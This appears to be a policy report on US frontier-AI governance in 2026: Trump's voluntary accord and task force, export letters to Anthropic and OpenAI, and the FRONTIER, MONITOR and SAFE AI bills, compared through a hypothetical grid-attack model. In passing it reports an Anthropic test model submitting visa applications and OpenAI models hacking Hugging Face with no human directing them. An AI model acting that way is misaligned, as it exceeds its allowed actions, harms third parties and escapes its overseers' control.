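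### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump returned to voluntary promises on September 29, when six companies signed an accord. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, a company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". The "super intelligence" order that Trump signed the same day only changed the government's name for AI.

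On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by officials including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first acted in response to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior, a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

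That wording is typical of a regulator, but Congress has not given the task force the power to fine anyone. Its members do run agencies with their own powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives the public about safety.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, Stan reported.

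In early December the task force and the six companies attached dates to the accord, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have its own minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

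A company could meet the accord's auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the accord doesn't set a date for finishing the audit. Each company also writes the standards it will be held to. The accord could still bring in auditors a year or more before Illinois requires them, but a company that backed out would face no fine.

### Does this amount to approval before release?

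The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December, in a parenthetical remark they did not argue for, that the act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the argument at greater length, calling the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* calls Gold Eagle, the program that carries out the June order's request for early access, something close to a gating mechanism. The White House denies that it approves releases.

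The two cases from June look quite different from an ordinary licensing system, in which a statute gives officials the power to refuse a license, officials apply a standard that applicants can read, and applicants can appeal.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export control law, on a doubtful reading | None publicly cited |
| Standard | Lutnick's judgment about the risk of diversion to foreign militaries | No published standard |
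| Appeal | To the export bureau, with very limited court review | No formal decision to appeal |

Anthropic's right of appeal was of little use. The export regulations let a company appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but that was Kessler, whose superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from the statute that companies normally use to have a court review an agency's reasoning. Anthropic could still have argued in court that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, but it chose to negotiate, and its technical staff were meeting officials within three days.

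The claim is accurate for June and early July, when officials decided who could use the best models of two companies. It goes too far as a description of a general system, because the public evidence concerns only those two companies and the formal license requirement lasted 18 days. The administration can threaten a company with a sudden export restriction, and a company that takes the threat seriously will ask the administration before it releases a model. This may work well against a large developer that serves its models from its own computers, but badly against one that publishes its weights, since the export rules have an exception for widely disseminated software.

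### Discretion compared with published requirements

Suppose the government worries about models that can break into hospital networks. It could publish a rule requiring that every covered model undergo 30 days of government testing, or an outcome standard, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on a simulated hospital. Officials could also decide case by case, as they did in June.

| | Case-by-case discretion | Published rule | Published outcome standard |
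|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low | High | High if the developer can run a similar test itself |
| Speed of adoption | Days | Usually months or years | Usually months or years, plus time to design the test |
| Accountability | Outsiders may not know that a decision was made | Anyone can check whether officials followed the rule | Anyone can compare the result with the limit, if officials publish it |

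Discretion can shorten the average delay but make release dates harder to predict. If officials clear four models in five immediately and hold the fifth for 100 days, the average delay is 20 days, less than under the rule. But a developer with a finished model can't tell a customer whether it will arrive tomorrow or in three months. Small developers may suffer most if they don't know what officials look for. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that only participating companies know the details of the White House framework, and that critics warn this gives some of them a head start.

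Discretion lets officials act quickly in an emergency. Lutnick acted shortly after Anthropic released the models, while an ordinary rule would have needed months of proposals and comments. If the flaw in the safeguards was as serious as reported, waiting for a rule would have been reckless. That is a good argument for an emergency power but not for handling every release this way, because officials have time to publish a requirement once the emergency has passed. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the normal process for revising binding requirements makes agencies consult openly and give reasons for each change. This helps keep the companies with the most technical knowledge from steering the agency, and it lets everyone else plan.

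The government can publish a standard that sets out the subjects, the passing score and the deadline for an answer while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

Discretion does worst on accountability. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the restrictions on Anthropic and that the law did not require such a review. The government did not publish the June letter, which the public could read only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a president could use approval to punish companies he dislikes. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, given that Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". OpenAI received similar treatment two weeks later, which counts against the June letter being mere retaliation, but with a published standard nobody would have to guess the government's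 motive. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Trump's statements and his administration's acts

Trump opened the June 2 order by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but ten days later his Commerce Secretary wrote the letter that took two products off the market worldwide. In September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in October his task force commissioned a study of AI's dangers to infrastructure and biosecurity. He praised self-policing on September 29, but within three weeks his officials were warning companies about what they would not tolerate.

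These positions are less contradictory if Trump objects mainly to general rules. His administration has issued no lasting requirement that applies to every frontier developer, and it has tried to remove those that states imposed. But it has been willing to use government power against a particular company over a particular model, citing national security. This can be far stricter for a developer than Biden's order, because an official can stop a release with a single letter. Biden's order was compulsory for every company above a published threshold, but it required only reports.

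## Bills in Congress and the fight over overriding state law

Congress could replace the administration's case-by-case decisions with a statute, and members have proposed this since 2023. In September of that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework under which developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a license from an independent oversight body. Congress never voted on it. In May 2025 the House instead passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

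LawAI describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". It would have added no federal protections, and only laws that applied to everyone, such as ordinary fraud law, would have survived.

### How preemption became a bargaining term

Congress can make federal requirements a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. The moratorium was in effect a ceiling that let states require nothing.

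In November 2025, President Trump revived the idea of overriding state AI laws by calling for "one Federal Standard". Republicans tried to attach an override to the annual defense bill, then dropped it. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said "both sides are kind of dug in", and rival groups were in a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that even with all three branches of government involved, overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so Republicans would have to offer Democrats something.

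In June 2026, two House members released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI companies. Their draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and imposed federal duties on frontier developers in exchange. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards.

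Few people liked the draft. LawAI called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and recommended against passing it, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors made both changes in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The table shows how the preemption and federal powers have changed.

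| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | No duties for developers |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Duties for frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier laws on three subjects, with no end date | Safety frameworks, audits, IVOs and emergency orders |
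| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | No stronger law | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft, which paired two of the strictest requirements under discussion with a broad override of state law. By September, negotiators were therefore treating preemption as something they could get only by making major concessions.

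The July bill would override state laws that require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, submit to outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws targeted. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws such as the public nuisance law in California's suit against OpenAI. They could probably also impose a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047, since it is not among the requirements the override covers. According to Trahan's office, the narrower override won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

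The bills of late 2026 no longer override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The bills' sponsors probably explain part of the change. Trahan has no formal Republican partner on her revised bill, so she no longer has to offer preemption to keep one. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, but she wants to let Utah and other states "set safeguards of their own".

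States also have more to lose from preemption than they did in July 2025, because three now have frontier laws and none did then. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so they have less reason to give up these laws for a weak federal one. However, passing a bill without preemption is harder than drafting one. Trump could veto any of the three bills, and he has asked for a single national standard, so preemption could well return when serious negotiations begin.

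### Who the July FRONTIER Act covers

The July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these companies into three tiers by their finances over the past 36 months, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Added duties |
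|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

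The spending test reaches well-funded companies with modest sales, which SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would miss. But a company must meet both financial tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and had no product to sell would stay there and would not need a framework or an auditor.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill directs the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these would be a reason to lower the compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could therefore fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back under it.

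### Frameworks, audits and verifiers

A large developer's framework would have to cover mostly the same topics as one under SB 53, including risk thresholds, protection of model weights and decisions about internal use. Unlike under SB 53, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A developer that published a careful account of its plan would still not comply if the plan fell below those minimums.

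The penalties are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 100 days late could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The July bill bans knowingly false or misleading statements in transparency reports. It also penalizes false information in a developer's registration and material misstatements in the report that a very large developer sends the government after an IVO's assessment.

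An auditor checks each year whether the developer follows its framework. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted records and interview staff.

An IVO has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any weakness, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days.

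The July bill penalizes developers for failing to hire an IVO, withholding records or skipping a report, but it sets no direct penalty for safeguards that the IVO finds fall short of the benchmark. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close this gap. If they don't, a developer could describe the repairs it intended to make, publish the IVO's criticism and release the model.

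IVOs would have strong protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess models that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But with this much protection, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its license.

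The bill's definition of a serious incident is much broader than SB 53's. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its models.

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached", referring to the emergency order.

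### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover training and internal use as well as release, so it would have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face hack if that model had posed such a risk. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not use distillation to evade the order.

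Many cases could depend on the definition of "imminent." The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act as soon as such a chance exists, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Fathom's request for earlier intervention assumed a narrower one.

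Anyone who violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could face ten years in prison. Developers also get protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary must give the facts behind a final order in writing, allow a hearing, state what would end the restriction, and publish the final order with any redactions. The developer can then challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

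The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, because the limit applies only to actions based in substantial part on catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military use. A future Secretary could try the same route by describing the danger as an export control issue.

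### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge developers against what the July bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches this level if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. As a formula, with B for the expected benefits, P for the probability of a catastrophe and L for the loss it would cause, a model passes if

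B > P × L

The test has some appeal because no safeguard can bring the risk to zero, and a regulator that ignored benefits might block a model that would save many lives. Drug regulators make a similar comparison, but they have trials that measure the benefit and the side effects in the same patients, and nobody can run a trial that measures the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The July bill leaves the estimates mostly to the IVO. A firm applying for a license proposes its own methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate, with advice from panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't call for similar panels on benefits. The developer has the sales figures, so it knows the most about the benefits, but it also has a strong incentive to estimate them optimistically.

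The bill also doesn't specify which benefits count. The table uses invented benefits to show how high the yearly probability of a $500 billion catastrophe could be before the model failed the test.

| What counts as a benefit | Value in a year | Highest probability that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything users gain from the model | $50 billion | Just under 10% |
| What they gain compared with the previous model | $2 billion | Just under 0.4% |
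| The developer's profit | $500 million | Just under 0.1% |

Under the first reading, a very popular model could have nearly a 10% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster and still pass. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows. The second reading seems more sensible, because users could keep using the previous model if officials blocked the new one.

The bill also doesn't set the period over which the IVO should compare benefits and danger. The period makes no difference if both build up steadily, but a model that is good at hacking may be most dangerous just after release, before companies have repaired the flaws it can find. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits each month and carries a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion disaster, entirely in the first month. The expected loss is $5 billion. The model fails if the IVO considers one month, when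 the benefits are $1 billion, but passes easily if the IVO considers a year, when they are $12 billion.

The comparison also includes all of the model's anticipated benefits but only catastrophic harms, so it leaves out fraud, lost jobs and attacks that injure 40 people.

The benchmark is weaker than ordinary negligence law in one important way. Negligence depends on whether each precaution is worth its cost, whereas this test compares only a model's total benefits with its total expected loss. A model with $50 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected catastrophic loss would pass even if its developer left out a $10 million filter that would halve that loss.

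Even if everyone agreed on the benefits, two honest IVOs could differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the probability of the disaster. A model with benefits of $2 billion passes easily if the IVO puts the yearly chance at 0.01%, since the expected loss is $50 million. At 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model fails. A clean record for the model would not show which estimate was right.

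The license rules would push IVOs toward caution. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail the benchmark, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. An IVO would therefore protect itself by listing every weakness it could find. This incentive is better than one to approve everything, but developers might start to treat long lists of criticism as routine.

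As written, the benchmark could identify only the clearest cases, such as a model with modest uses and a serious chance of starting an epidemic. The Under Secretary could make it more useful by using the bill's power to set minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could specify a time period, count only a model's improvement over existing models, and set a maximum probability of harm that applies regardless of the benefits. The result would depend more on those requirements than on the statute's wording.

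### Reactions to the July bill and the November revision

The July bill's sponsors included three Republicans and three Democrats, who presented it as a risk-based national framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of frontier AI, called the bill the strongest safety proposal to date, though Purser had criticized the June draft and still wanted improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seemed less enthusiastic, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

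Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's November revision, although Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him. Like the July bill, the revision relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but unlike that bill, it would leave stronger state laws in force. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have more freedom than under the rival bills, but states that found the federal requirements too weak could add their own.

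### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the checking. It comes closest to what Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

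The FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless officials act to stop it, while the MONITOR Act requires a license, so the model stays off the market until officials approve it. The same doubtful test result could therefore lead to opposite outcomes under the two bills. Licensing is safer when officials are slow to notice a danger, but it delays harmless models when approval is slow.

A shortage of verifiers would also do more damage under licensing. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to hire an IVO until a year after officials license one with room for a client. Under licensing, suppose seven developers each needed approval for four models a year and three IVOs shared the work. Each IVO would have to assess nine or ten models. If it had one qualified team and each assessment took six weeks, the work would take more than a year, and finished models would have to wait for approval.

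Three months earlier, Schiff (2026) argued for independent checks in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Schiff compared AI with social media, where Congress had left companies to regulate themselves and, in Schiff's view, failed. Schiff wanted a law requiring every AI company to accept "truly independent monitors" inside the company.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

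Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released the text of a discussion draft on December 2, according to another release on Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

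This avoids verifiers who depend on the developer's money, but it requires a much larger agency. Placing 20 government evaluators at each of seven developers, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $42 million a year. That is about three to four times the current budget of CAISI, the government's testing center, not counting computing power.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face hack is an obvious example, since OpenAI said that no human directed the models' actions. Liability is less clear when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, because the model is doing what its user intended.

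The most unusual part of the draft is what its supporters call pacing. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development, and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors with little human involvement.

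A limit on capability growth is an outcome standard. CAISI might, for instance, let the success rate of a developer's models on a hacking test double no more than once every six months. But a developer learns a model's score only during or after training, so it might have to shelve a model that exceeded the limit. A limit on computing power is a prescriptive rule and much easier to obey, but developers could get around it by training more efficiently. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the lowest estimate reported earlier, a developer whose computing power was frozen for two years could by the end do what had taken nine times as much computing power at the start.

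Jacobs defended the bill by saying "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She described it as a minimum standard for the states. Maloy emphasized clear rules and outside checks, which may appeal more to Republicans.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed the first IVO the next day, developers would have another year to hire it, for a total of about 18 months.

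### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's policy blueprint, published in June, begins with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development. Khan calls this the "spine" of the document. OpenAI reported early signs of it in existing systems and expected it to increase competition among developers and nations. It wrote that societies would need ways to "shape the trajectory of AI development". This supports the concern behind the SAFE draft's limits on pace, but agreeing that society needs some control is much easier than accepting a particular limit on one's own research. In early December, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future.

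Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

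Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to block a model. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's draft gives developers much better protection against an official who acts out of political hostility, a reasonable concern for the company that received the June letter. But if the danger is real, the public would remain exposed to it while the case is argued.

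Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, officials restricted two models with a letter, a power they would lose if a court case became the only way to restrict a model. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later.

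Anthropic told Politico that its draft bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives the company some credit because a test that a court can enforce is more useful than voluntary principles, but adds that companies tend to propose standards they can already meet. The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

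| Proposal | Form | Standard for a model | Who checks | Who can block it | Liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Management-based | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Auditors and licensed IVOs | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | No new claims against developers | Overrides frontier laws on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Management-based | No binding federal standard | IVOs | The government | None known | Stronger laws stay |
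| MONITOR Act | Licensing | Whatever approval requires | IVOs | The government, by withholding approval | None known | Stronger laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government standards and liability | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Developers pay for some unintended actions | Stronger laws stay |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation | No imminent risk above the damage threshold | Registered evaluators | A judge, at the government's request | None known | Overrides some laws |

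### One dangerous model under five laws

Suppose a developer operating in California has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its tests suggest that the model, acting alone, could break into an electricity company's control systems and cause $2 billion in physical damage. The developer wants to release the model in 30 days. An outside evaluator starts work on the day the tests end, becomes convinced of the danger on day 7 and finishes a full assessment on day 28. Assume each law is fully in force.

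Under SB 53, the model exceeds the compute threshold, and the developer's revenue makes it a large developer. The feared attack fits the definition of catastrophic risk because no human would be overseeing it. But a worrying test result is not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to report it within 15 days. The developer must follow its own framework, include any risk from internal use in its next quarterly summary to the state, and summarize the tests when it releases the model. California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release that the framework permits. If the developer releases the model when the framework forbids it, the maximum fine for that breach is $1 million, about four to five hours of the company's revenue.

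Under the **July FRONTIER Act**, the developer is in the top tier, so it must have an IVO. The test result doesn't start the 72-hour deadline for incident reports here either. But if the IVO decides on day 7 that the safeguards are inadequate and the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. The table assumes that the Secretary acts on the day the referral arrives and finds the danger too urgent to give notice first.

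| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The IVO refers the model, and the Secretary issues a provisional order that stops the release |
| 20 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 50 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 20 |
| 55 | The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 145 | A final order issued on day 55 ends unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

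Until there is a final order, the developer can bring only a constitutional claim in court. Ignoring the order for 30 days could cost it $300 million, more than its average monthly revenue of $167 million. The outcome depends on whether the IVO finds the risk "imminent". If it finds the safeguards inadequate but the risk not yet imminent, the developer must explain its plans and publish the criticism, but it can probably release the model on day 30.

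The result changes if the model needs a criminal to direct it at each step. SB 53 would probably not cover that risk, because a human would be overseeing the attack. The July bill would cover it, since its definition includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer can't release the model on day 30 without approval. An IVO's doubts would presumably count against the application, and the government would not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the approval requirement would not by itself stop the developer from using the model internally, where a mistake could also lead to an attack.

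Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would already be inside the company and would have tested the model before the company's own employees could use it, without waiting for a referral. If the model failed the government's standard, the developer would have to fix it or leave it unreleased, and the Secretary could block the release. If the model later attacked an electricity company without anyone intending it, the developer would be liable. But if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, most of these protections would not be in place until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could use only emergency orders.

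**Anthropic's draft.** The feared cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, and $2 billion is above the threshold. The evaluator must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The evaluator was convinced on day 7 but didn't finish until day 28, so the report could reach the Commerce Department as late as day 31, a day after release. The department would then have to persuade a judge to block the model. The draft lets the government block a model's use as well as its release, so the government could still shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer had published the weights, the court's order would come too late.

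### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. House members introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, but neither chamber has passed it, and Trahan has since replaced it with her own revision. The MONITOR Act has been before the Senate for only a few days. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking experts and the relevant committees for comments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals have no legal standing unless a member of Congress introduces them.

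The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress. Democrats will set the agenda there, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. So far, the three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.
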